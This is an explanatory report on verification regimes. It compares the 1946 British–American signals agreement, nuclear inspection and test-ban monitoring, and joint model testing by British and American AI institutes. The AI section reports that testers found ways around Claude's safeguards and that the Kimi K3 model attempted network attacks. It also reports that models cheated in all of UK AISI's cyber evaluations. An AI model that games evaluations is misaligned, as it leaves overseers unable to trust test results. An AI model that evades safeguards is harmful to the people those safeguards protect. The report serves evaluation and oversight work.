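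The drafts of 31 October had allowed a party to withhold a method without telling anyone. The duty to give notice appears only in the text that the secretaries circulated after the meeting, and the minutes do not record who asked for it. The duty partly addresses Travis's worry about suspicion, because a partner that knows roughly what it is missing has less reason to imagine something worse.

Corderman had more success with a smaller change. The draft required the parties to exchange supporting material from other sources when it was "necessary" for technical work. He expected technicians in different agencies to disagree about what was necessary, so the meeting changed the word to "applicable", which was an easier standard to meet.

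### Outsiders, Dominions and business

The third-party rule made both boards responsible for any dealings with outsiders. Neither could reveal that the agreement existed. If Washington wanted to exchange intercepts with a European government, for example, it first had to get London's consent. It could then make the arrangement without telling London exactly which channels it used, but it had to share whatever it obtained. The sharing requirement discouraged each partner from using outsiders to gain an advantage over the other.

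Outsiders learned of the agreement despite its secrecy, well before NSA approved the text for release in 2010. The 1950s redraft had already relaxed that secrecy slightly by allowing the partners to reveal the agreement to a third party if both consented.

The Dominions, such as Canada and Australia, were neither parties to the agreement nor third parties under it. The London board could make arrangements with them as long as it kept the Americans informed. The Americans needed the board's approval to deal with any Dominion except Canada. For Canada, they had to obtain the board's views before completing an arrangement, but the board could not veto it.

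Commodore Thomas Inglis of the US Navy had wanted to let the Americans deal with every Dominion on the Canadian terms. F. H. Hinsley of the British delegation said Britain should have a preferred position with the Dominions, though he conceded it could not claim complete authority over their agencies or act alone on behalf of Canada's. Redman supported the British version because he thought wartime experience showed a need for tighter control in the Dominions, and Inglis gave way.

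The agreement then specified who had to approve each group of readers:

| Readers of the intelligence | Who had to approve them |
|---|---|
| In the United States | The American board |
| In Britain and its colonies | The London board |
| In Canada | Either board |
| In the other Dominions | The London board |
| In any third country | Both boards together |

Corderman objected to the Canadian rule because Canada could play the two boards off against each other. Travis said the lines of authority within Canada were too unstable for new arrangements, and the meeting left the rule unchanged.

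Corderman's concern was reasonable. In a discussion after Canada made a request in September 1946, its representative, a Mr Crean, said that his country wanted to feel free to ask American centres for intelligence. The minutes of the American board, now renamed USCIB, also record him saying that Canada had recently asked London for translations of French diplomatic messages and was receiving them. Canada already had one supplier and was approaching the other, though it was not necessarily playing the boards off against each other.

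Under a further clause, each board could deal with the other country's agencies only through that country's board or with its approval. In February 1946 the American delegation to a technical conference recommended that the American board receive complete information on all the deciphered intelligence that London supplied to the FBI (NSA, 1946). After the wartime quarrels in Washington, the board did not want a rival agency to have its own private supply of intelligence.

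The partners also restricted commercial use. Under paragraph 9, neither could pass intelligence to anyone who would exploit it for business without notifying the other and getting its consent each time. The appendices banned giving it, even with consent, to any office from which it might reach a person who could use it for commercial gain, so they covered leaks as well as deliberate sales. Britain and America were commercial competitors as well as allies, and a partner that suspected the other of helping its own exporters would have had a good reason to start withholding intelligence.

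### Dividing the work in 1946

The boards signed the agreement without allocating any country or cipher to either side. At the November meeting, some American officers had wanted to finish the most important appendices before signing, because the agreement was too general to guide the technicians. Hinsley warned that this could take many months. Travis and Redman wanted to start quickly, so the participants chose to put the agreement into force before working out the details.

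The 1946 appendices expressed a strong wish for the two centres to make "all possible division of labour" and gradually integrate their efforts more fully. In the meantime, the centres would keep removing "unwanted" duplication through suggestions and agreement. The word "unwanted" left room for repeated work that both sides wanted, perhaps as a check. But the appendices also allowed each party to choose work that basically suited its own needs, which could prevent a division of labour whenever both needed the same thing.

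The technical appendix drafted in February 1946 described how the partners would learn of overlaps. The sections doing the work would report regularly on every cipher system they were studying, including any effort they had stopped or cut back and, where possible, any planned change of emphasis. Each side would also tell the other roughly how many people it had on each phase of the work. Each could then choose its own tasks with some idea of what its partner was doing.

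To divide the work fully, the partners also needed better communications. A centre that gives up a task has to receive the other centre's results quickly enough to use them, and in 1946 the telegraph links and secure mail across the Atlantic were not good enough. The partners acknowledged in the appendices that full division of labour would have to wait. They could also reduce the exchange if it took up too many of their staff.

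British and American work certainly overlapped to some extent. Lux Ex Umbra (2008), a blog on Canadian signals intelligence, cites an internal NSA history as showing that French communications supplied half of the US Army codebreakers' finished reports in mid-1946. London was also working on French diplomatic messages and sending translations to Canada. The two centres may have been reading different messages or ciphers, so the overlap may not have been wasted effort, but clearly neither wanted to leave French diplomacy entirely to the other.

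### Why the 1948 revision refused fixed tasks

British and American experts met from 15 to 26 July 1948 to revise the appendices, according to The National Archives' *Appendices agreed at the Technical Conference*. Their new introduction dropped the promise to divide the work as far as possible. Both parties still wanted to eliminate unnecessary duplication, but neither would accept "formal and fixed commitments" to particular tasks.

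The reason they gave was that a fixed allocation would stop an agency from shifting its effort to a new target, which it might want to do itself or which the departments that read its intelligence might require. An agency that had promised its partner to cover one country might have to break the promise as soon as its own government faced a crisis in another.

The 1946 text had treated better communications between the two centres as the condition for closer integration. The 1948 text noted progress in those links, but the partners still preferred a looser arrangement. This suggests that the harder problem was each government's wish to direct its own codebreakers.

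They replaced the 1946 promise with an informal allocation. Either side could take on a task and either could alter the allocation when it needed to, sometimes without prior notice. Three duties made this less risky for the side that was relying on its partner:

- A party that accepted a task had to supply the results, by radio if the other wanted them that way.
- If it was forced to drop the task, it had to tell the other party as soon as possible.
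- If it handed the task over and its listening stations had been picking up messages that nobody else could hear, it had to make every effort to keep collecting them.

The third duty protected interception, the part of the work that a partner could not rebuild later. For example, London might be covering one country's diplomatic traffic while Washington's staff work on something else. If a crisis elsewhere forces London to move its cryptanalysts, Washington can assign new people to the ciphers, and the technical material it has been receiving will help them catch up. But if only a British station can receive that country's transmissions and it stops intercepting them, the messages sent in the following weeks are lost permanently.

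Washington would still have a gap in coverage between London's withdrawal and its own first results. To avoid this entirely, a partner had to keep a small team on the same target and accept some of the duplication that the allocation was supposed to remove. The appendices gave no figure for how much overlap was worth keeping.

### Common principles and separate rulebooks

The partners wrote common principles for who could read the intelligence, and each government then issued its own regulations to suit its departments. Each had to send its regulations to the other so that both would interpret the principles the same way. The February 1946 draft had required this before the regulations came into force. Under the 1946 appendices, each side only had to forward them for information, so a partner might learn of a bad regulation after people had begun to follow it.

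Under both versions, people could see an item only if they needed it for their work. Each side kept a full list of people cleared for the most secret material. It told the other side which departments received that material and roughly how many people in each were cleared, but did not share their names. Each side could therefore notice if the number of cleared people on the other side was growing quickly.

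The appendices sorted the material by how much harm a leak would do:

- **Special intelligence** came mainly from deciphering messages. It was top secret, because it could reveal that a cipher was no longer safe.
- **Traffic intelligence** came mainly from studying call signs, networks and the location of transmitters, and it was secret.
- **Raw traffic** showed no sign of any work on it and normally had the lowest grade, confidential.

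The 1948 revision let the partners class the products of some very weak ciphers as traffic intelligence, which made them easier to distribute. It also let either side raise an item to the top grade because of its contents. A party that wanted unusually tight limits on who could read an item it had produced could ask the other to apply similar limits.

The 1948 experts also planned how to relax the rules in a war or emergency. The two boards would keep an agreed list of field and medium-grade ciphers whose products they could move down a grade when war came. Lower-ranking commanders could then receive tactical intelligence that would otherwise stop at headquarters. In exceptional cases an officer could start work before the security checks were complete. By agreeing the list in peacetime, the partners avoided negotiating over each cipher while troops waited for the information.

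The appendices relaxed the limits on who could read the intelligence, but not the protection of its sources. Both the 1946 and 1948 versions kept the wartime rule that commanders normally needed a cover story before attacking a target that intelligence had revealed. The 1948 version also told anyone who wanted to act without cover to consider what other commands and future operations would lose if the source disappeared.

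The partners also tried to protect the secrets people knew. From 1948, someone who had stopped working with special intelligence was supposed to wait a year before taking an assignment that might expose him to capture or to questioning by a third party. For traffic intelligence, the wait was three months. Experts based both periods on the communications techniques then in use.

### Enforcement and the break with Australia

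The agreement named no arbitrator and set no penalties. Each side stationed liaison staff at the other's centre, where they could see some of the work. A party that thought the other was breaking the rules could protest or withhold its methods. Either party could end the agreement at any time by giving notice, without proving a breach.

The Dominions were more exposed, because any Dominion agency that took part had to accept the rules on third parties, distribution and commercial use without a vote on them or a promise that the exchange would continue. This had serious consequences for Australia in 1948.

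American and British codebreakers had been decrypting wartime cables between Moscow and its intelligence officers abroad, in a project now known as Venona. The cables showed that Soviet intelligence had obtained British documents from inside Australia's Department of External Affairs. In 1948 the United States stopped sending Australia classified information of any kind. The ban did not depend on the signals agreement, which gave Washington no specific procedure for suspending a Dominion.

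The United States could also put pressure on Australia through Britain. State Department papers on a separate information-sharing arrangement, part of which the American and British governments approved in August 1948, counted Britain, the Dominions and India as separate nations. They also restated the principle that Britain would seek American consent before releasing American or joint information to a third nation. Under such terms, Britain could not simply give Australia the American information it had lost access to. Britain also had a strong reason to want the leak fixed, because it was developing missiles with Australia and wanted American research for the work.

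The secrecy of the source made it harder to restore intelligence sharing. Sir Percy Sillitoe, head of the British security service MI5, went to Canberra in February 1948 to warn the government, but at first he could not explain where the evidence came from because he had to protect the codebreaking. Australian officials had reason to doubt an accusation they could not examine. Prime Minister Ben Chifley eventually agreed to create a new security service, the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, in March 1949. The Americans resumed sharing in stages and had largely restored it by about 1952.

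The suspension seems to have worked, since Australia made the change its partners wanted and got its access back. But it took around four years and punished the whole Australian government for a leak in one department. The United States could also suspend Australia without much harm to itself. If it had cut off Britain in the same way, it would have lost the intercepts and solutions that Britain was sending every day.

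Australia later gained a firmer place in the arrangement. According to the NSA, the partners extended the agreement to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

### Two boards and no joint command

Neither the agreement nor the 1948 introduction created a joint agency with its own director, staff or budget. The partners adopted common technical terms and planned together for emergencies, but neither country's officers could order the other's sections to start or stop a task. Both boards had to approve any arrangement between the agencies.

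Getting the boards' approval for changes became slow as the technical rules multiplied. In 1955 the boards authorised the directors of NSA and GCHQ, the successors of the wartime codebreaking organisations, to change several technical appendices by agreement between themselves, as long as they kept to existing policy. The following year, officials decided not to make the process of recording these decisions too formal, and left the directors to continue exchanging letters and signals.

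## Nuclear inspection and test monitoring

States that promise not to build or test nuclear weapons want evidence that other states are keeping the same promise. Some of it comes from inspectors, who visit nuclear plants to count and measure the uranium and plutonium there, and some comes from monitoring stations, which detect traces of explosions. Many of the states in nuclear agreements distrust one another, unlike the British and American codebreakers, who had already cooperated during the war. These states need ways to share inspectors and instruments without relying on one another's word, so some proposals for an international AI evaluator borrow from their methods.

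### Two inspectorates in the same plants

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from 1958 and has its own inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants worldwide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In the early 1970s the two organisations therefore agreed that both would inspect the plants in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states. Euratom knew these plants well, but it belonged to the states it was inspecting, so governments elsewhere had good reason to want a second inspectorate.

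Euratom's inspectors did the work at some plants while the IAEA's inspectors watched, and at other plants they worked as a joint team. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by two IAEA officials, Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes a good deal of waste under both arrangements. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many for its own laboratories, and say that about half the total would have been enough. Each organisation was also developing its own video surveillance system.

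On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and Euratom's commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, signed the New Partnership Approach to replace both arrangements. The inspectorates would plan inspections together and share instruments and laboratories. Under the principle of "one job, one person", an inspector from either body could do a task alone. Quality checks would let both bodies use the result and still reach their own conclusions.

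Blix told the IAEA's board that June that he assumed its members would accept a genuine partnership but would not let the agency delegate its work to Euratom. He insisted that the agency have all the information it needed to judge for itself.

At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors would verify the whole stock of nuclear material once a year and make three shorter quarterly visits. One inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom could make a quarterly visit alone. A Euratom inspector visiting alone could install or remove the sealed cameras that recorded the fuel between visits. The IAEA could check the seals to see whether anyone had opened a camera, and use a device attached to the camera to see where it had been. Staff from both bodies would then review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

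A quality check can repeat just a sample of the measurements. Suppose one inspector weighs 100 containers and falsifies 20 of the weights. After the first inspector has finished, an inspector from the other body picks ten containers at random and reweighs them. This check will find at least one false weight about nine times in ten. But if the first inspector falsified only one weight, the same check would miss it nine times in ten, so the right sample size depends on how much material would matter.

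### How much work the partnership saved

Thorstensen and Chitumbo measure the savings in person-days of inspection. They give figures for three plants that made nuclear fuel, two of them using mixed oxide, a blend of uranium and plutonium:

| Where the IAEA inspected | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed-oxide plant | About 650 | 330 |
| Another mixed-oxide plant | About 410 | 290 in 1993 |
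| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All plants under the agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

They expected the second mixed-oxide plant to need only 150 days once it had all the planned instruments. Cameras and sensors would then let inspectors visit for four or five days a month instead of staying there continuously.

The total fell by 60%, but the partnership does not account for all of the drop. Two large plants had shut down, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate the effect of the shutdowns from that of the new rules. The first mixed-oxide plant was also not fully operating. Some of the reduction came from dropping inspections that the IAEA's own criteria had never required, which the agency might have done without a new agreement. The figures count only the IAEA's inspectors, so they do not show whether Euratom's inspectors had to do more.

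The 1992 changes gave the IAEA more staff time for other work. World Nuclear News' *Blanket EU nuclear safeguards deal* describes this as the purpose of the changes, which let the agency put more resources into regions with weaker arrangements. Thorstensen and Chitumbo mention inspections in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union as part of that other work. Plant operators also faced fewer conflicting demands from the two inspectorates.

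### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes (circulated by the IAEA as INFCIRC/395). They inspect each other through a joint body, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The IAEA also inspects both countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

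Each country has a direct interest in finding anything the other may be hiding. An official of a large regional organisation may feel that interest less strongly. Mutual inspection protects the two neighbours from each other but gives everyone else less protection, because the two governments could agree to overlook each other's breaches. The IAEA's inspections guard against such an agreement.

### Sharing an instrument without trusting the partner

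Automated nuclear plants need expensive measuring instruments in their process areas. The IAEA shares many of these with Euratom, ABACC, national authorities or the plant's operator, which saves money and can reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. But a partner with access to an instrument could tamper with it.

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), by Tolk of the American laboratory Sandia and Zendel of the IAEA, explains how the agency deals with this risk. Unless its director general orders otherwise, the agency must treat the partner as a potential adversary with a government's resources. It assumes that this adversary knows everything about the instrument except the passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can make an exact counterfeit of the casing.

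The first protection is a physical enclosure that holds the sensor, its cables and its electronics and shows signs of any attempt to open it. The IAEA closes the enclosure with its own seal or a common seal, and the partner may open it only when an IAEA representative is present.

Before each reading leaves the enclosure, the instrument then uses a secret key to calculate a code from the reading and the time of measurement. If anyone changes the reading on the way, the code will no longer match. The IAEA can therefore confirm which sensor took the measurement, when it was taken and that nobody has altered it since.

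Whether this protects both inspectorates depends on who holds which keys. If both held the same secret key, either could forge a reading and the other would be unable to tell. A digital signature avoids this because the instrument keeps the signing key inside the enclosure, and each inspectorate has a public key that can check signatures but cannot create them. Euratom and the IAEA could then exchange readings, and each could check what it received without relying on the other.

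Code cannot prove that the sensor measured the right thing. Tolk and Zendel warn that an adversary could place shielding or an extra radiation source near a sample. The sensor would then produce a correctly signed reading of a rigged scene, so inspectors need other ways to check what is in front of the sensor.

The timing of data sharing matters too, because every instrument has some measurement error. Suppose a plant holds 100 kg of plutonium and the instrument reads 99 kg. If the operator sees that reading before declaring its stock, it can declare 99 kg and remove 1 kg without creating a discrepancy. Tolk and Zendel therefore want the operator to declare its stock before it sees the data. They also warn that a partner with live data will know when an instrument has failed and could exploit the failure.

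Partners find these rules frustrating. They may have to wait for the IAEA before repairing a broken instrument, the agency must approve and install every software update, and they may never see some of the data. Tolk and Zendel report that partners ask, "Why don't you trust us?" They answer that the trust these partners want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, and the IAEA could not then defend its conclusions. Without such protections, they add, the agency could not tell whether anyone had tampered with its equipment.

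This is a good answer to a plant operator but a weaker one to Euratom, because Euratom also has to defend its own conclusions. A rule that neither inspectorate could open the enclosure without the other would protect both equally.

### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, according to Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026). The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The Vienna-based preparatory commission of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is already building and running the monitoring network.

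The treaty text published by the CTBTO provides for 321 stations:

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Shocks in the ground, with a continuous flow of data |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Shocks in the ground, with data on request |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air, and at 40 stations also radioactive gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
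| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the ocean |

The CTBTO's monitoring system has 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, said in a 2026 interview with Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that the system was more than 90% ready and that 188 states had signed the nuclear test ban treaty.

Each host state owns and operates its stations and sends their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty's international staff, the Technical Secretariat, supervise the network, and hosts must let them in to check equipment and communication links. A state that pays to build or upgrade a station can deduct the cost from its contributions to the organisation's budget, up to half its contribution in any year.

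The centre processes the signals and gives all members of the test-ban treaty equal access to everything it holds, including the raw data. This goes further than the 1946 signals agreement, which let Britain and the United States withhold their methods. Any member can ask for the centre's data analysis techniques, have its own software installed at the centre, or ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event. All the other members can see the experts' analysis.

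The centre screens out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary man-made explosions, and it scores how well each event fits its screening criteria. Member states, rather than the centre, judge whether an event was a nuclear test, and they can also use their own satellites and other intelligence.

Leaving the judgement to the states means the centre never has to accuse one of the governments that pay for it. It also makes disputes harder to settle. A state can base an accusation partly on intelligence it refuses to show others, and the shared data may not be enough to prove the accusation right or wrong. Floyd said the network could detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world, but the treaty also bans smaller explosions.

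### The vote for an on-site inspection

Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a nuclear test can request an inspection of the site. The director general must pass the request to the suspected state within six hours, and that state then has 72 hours to explain. If the explanation does not satisfy the requesting state, the Executive Council decides whether to inspect.

The council will have 51 members, according to the treaty text in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). An inspection will need at least 30 votes in favour to go ahead, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The state requesting the inspection and the state it suspects may join the discussion but may not vote.

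The seats are divided among six regions, and the three largest groups have 10, 10 and 9 members. Their combined 29 votes are one short of the number needed to approve an inspection, so approval requires support from at least four regions. This makes it difficult for one alliance to use inspections against its rivals. The rule could also protect a state that has violated the treaty if enough governments abstain to avoid offending it.

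Continuing an inspection is easier than starting one. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval, and they can carry on unless a majority of the council votes to stop them within 72 hours. A majority can also allow drilling or extend the inspection's normal 60-day limit by up to 70 days. The inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres.

The inspected state can keep inspectors away from secrets unrelated to nuclear testing, but it must then make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way. The inspectors' report describes the access they received and goes to every member, so a state cannot hide that it blocked them. Kalkar and colleagues similarly ask that AI evaluators be able to report what information they were missing.

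The CTBTO cannot carry out on-site inspections until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia. The United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies, but the CTBTO cannot yet send inspectors to check.

### The Russian stations that went silent in 2019

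On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five employees of the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. A CTBTO representative told the Russian news agency TASS that the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov had stopped sending data on 10 August because of a connection failure. These were the two stations closest to the explosion. Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) cites a simulation posted by Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, in which the stations went offline just before radioactive particles were likely to reach them.

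Stations at Bilibino, Zalesovo and Peleduy also stopped transmitting. By 13 August only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were sending data (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). Peleduy and Bilibino were back by 20 August and began to send the readings they had stored. Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues".

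Many analysts suspected that Russia had cut off the data deliberately. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of one another. It was even less likely that they would do so within days of a nearby radiological accident.

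The calculation effectively rules out separate breakdowns at the five stations, but not a single fault in a network they all used, which is roughly what Russia claimed. That fault would have had to occur, by coincidence, between the accident and the time the particles reached the nearest stations. Deliberate interruption is more likely, although the evidence does not prove it.

Russia may have had reasons to interrupt the data. Radioactive particles can reveal what kind of device released them, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California thought Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the institute, suggested in DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that Russia did not want others to have information about a release. Pollack adds that it may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or hide the engine's design.

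Outsiders still learned a good deal from evidence that the shared network had not supplied. The Middlebury researchers used satellite images and ship-tracking records to work out what Russia had probably been testing, and Russia's own weather service later published a list of radioactive isotopes found in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Pollack says the list confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission but revealed little else.

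Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called sending data "strictly voluntary" and said that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. He was right that a missile accident is not a nuclear test. The treaty would require members to provide data from their stations and forbid them to interfere with the monitoring, but it was not in force. Webb also reports that Russia accused the CTBTO of meddling by sharing information with the public. The treaty guarantees access only to its members.

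All the signatories had the same right to the stations' data, and none received any while the stations were silent. Russia was probably better informed, because it ran the stations and had its own monitors near the site. Vladimir Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he did not know who the stations reported to but that the president was receiving complete updates, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuels Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast*. Equal access to a data centre therefore does not give members equal access to what a sensor records. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has a similar advantage over an outside evaluator, because it can cut the evaluator's connection and continue testing alone.

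Authentication would not have solved this problem. A signature can show that nobody has altered a stored reading, but it does not help when a host sends the reading late or the station never took one.

A reliability rule would not have solved it either. Stations must be online at least 98% of the time, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. If the CTBTO measures this over a year, a station can be offline for about seven days and still meet the standard, so a host could schedule all of that downtime for a week when it had something to hide.

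Stations in other countries offer better protection because a host cannot switch off its neighbours' sensors. Zerbo said that the CTBTO was analysing data from along the possible path of the radioactive plume. If Russia had carried out a large underground test, foreign seismic stations would have detected the shock. But seismic signals alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. That proof can come from radioactive particles and gases, which may take days to drift across a border and become more dilute on the way.

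Russia has continued to take part in the network. As it prepared to revoke its ratification in October 2023, Ryabkov said that it would keep sharing its data and receiving data from others, according to TASS's *Moratorium on nuclear tests remains*. The CTBTO certified the last of Russia's 32 facilities that December. Russia's defence ministry had helped build it, according to CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data*. Floyd said in 2026 that Russia was still operating its stations and sending their data to Vienna.

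Even with the treaty in force, a state that stopped sending data would not automatically lose access to everyone else's. The other members could suspend its rights, but only after asking it to fix the problem and then agreeing by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

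## Government AI institutes testing models together

The British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, can test a model before its release only if the developer chooses to supply it, and neither can block the release afterwards. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have a right to enter plants under treaties that governments have signed.

### What the voluntary agreements provide

CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, because a public model might refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out.

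When a developer lets CAISI test its models, evaluators from other US government agencies can also take part. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists.

In October 2024, UK AISI said it had focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general tasks. The institute can therefore choose which models it wants to test, but developers decide whether to provide them. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the institute passes its findings to developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards before release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute also uses its findings with national security partners and "international counterparts".

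The British institute seems to get more out of its access. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This evidence is not conclusive, because developers write these documents and CAISI may have reported some findings only in classified form. Funding probably explains part of any real difference. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer reported in July that UK AISI had nearly six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff.

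CAISI has also struggled to influence its own government. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable only days after CAISI seems to have tested the model, and Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

### Joint tests from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. Neither could guarantee that access on its own, because the models belonged to companies. Later that year they jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI lists both tests on its website, the first published on 19 November and the second on 18 December.

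Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* summarises the published results. Claude did far better than other models in biological research, but the testers found several ways around its safeguards. OpenAI's o1 performed about as well overall as the company's earlier GPT-4o and posed similar cybersecurity risks.

Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic complained that the British and American institutes did not use standardised tests. The complaint was reasonable, because a developer that gets different scores from two governments needs to know whether the model or the method caused the difference. But if the institutes used identical tests, any mistake in a test would affect both institutes' results. The institutes could standardise how they report tests and still build some of the tests separately.

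By September 2025 both institutes were also helping Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in their safeguards. The companies gave UK AISI tools and details of their safeguards that they had not made public. A tester who only asks a model questions and scores the answers does not need this much access.

In July 2026 the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to let anyone download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July.

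CAISI (2026) describes two tests of whether Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model can exploit each one. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that a model has to attack in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

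| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited far enough to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its average was low, but it completed one attack, which shows that it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without help. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

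The institutes did not need early access from Moonshot because the public could already use Kimi K3. However, they could run only a few tests because of how the company hosted the model. Once the weights are public, any institute can repeat the tests on the same version without worrying that the developer will change it or cut off access.

The institutes presented every result under their joint name, so readers cannot tell which of them ran which test. Their agreement on the network attack would be a useful check if both ran it separately, but the joint name adds little evidence if one ran it and the other read the report.

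In June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. But the Kimi K3 results came out in July, and CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which was released in mid-June. The ban seems to have had exceptions, at least for Chinese models. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

UK AISI continued to publish findings on American models, including GPT-6 Astra in September and Mythos 5 in October. With two institutes, one government cannot stop both from publishing, but this protects the public only if the institute that can still publish also still has access to the models.

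### The ten-member network

UK AISI and CAISI also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

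In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. According to UK AISI, the exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Kenyan staff wrote tasks for it. A country can contribute local knowledge in this way even if it can't afford to build a whole test.

In 2026 the network turned to written guidance. It published a list of key practices and open questions in February, and in July its members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document. This is meant for third-party evaluators, meaning those outside the company that built the model. It covers how to:

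- define what an evaluation is for and choose suitable benchmarks;
- keep both the model's settings and the scoring comparable;
- get a model's best performance on the task in question;
- keep logs and find faults while running the tests.

Test settings can change a result a great deal. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If one institute stops an agent after 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and another allows 100 million, the agent might fail the first institute's test and pass the second's, even though both measured correctly. The Kimi K3 assessment states its limit of 100 million tokens for the network attack, so another tester can match it.

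Scores can also mislead when the settings match. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If one institute counts a task as solved when the model has found a way around it and another does not, their scores will differ. Only logs of what the model did can show why, so logs are as important as scores in a joint test.

UK AISI gives away some of its testing software. This lets smaller institutes run comparable tests at lower cost, but any faults in the software also affect their tests.

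### Secret tests and limited budgets

The Canadian institute published its own paper on what evaluators should share. It argues that they should be as open as possible but use "selective disclosure". They should clearly explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack data and ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help an attacker or let developers train on the questions.

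The 1946 signals agreement similarly allowed a partner to withhold a method as long as it described the method's significance. A description is enough for a government to decide whether to take a finding seriously, but not for a second institute to rerun the test. That institute has to obtain the secret questions privately or write its own. Writing new questions takes more work but gives a more independent check.

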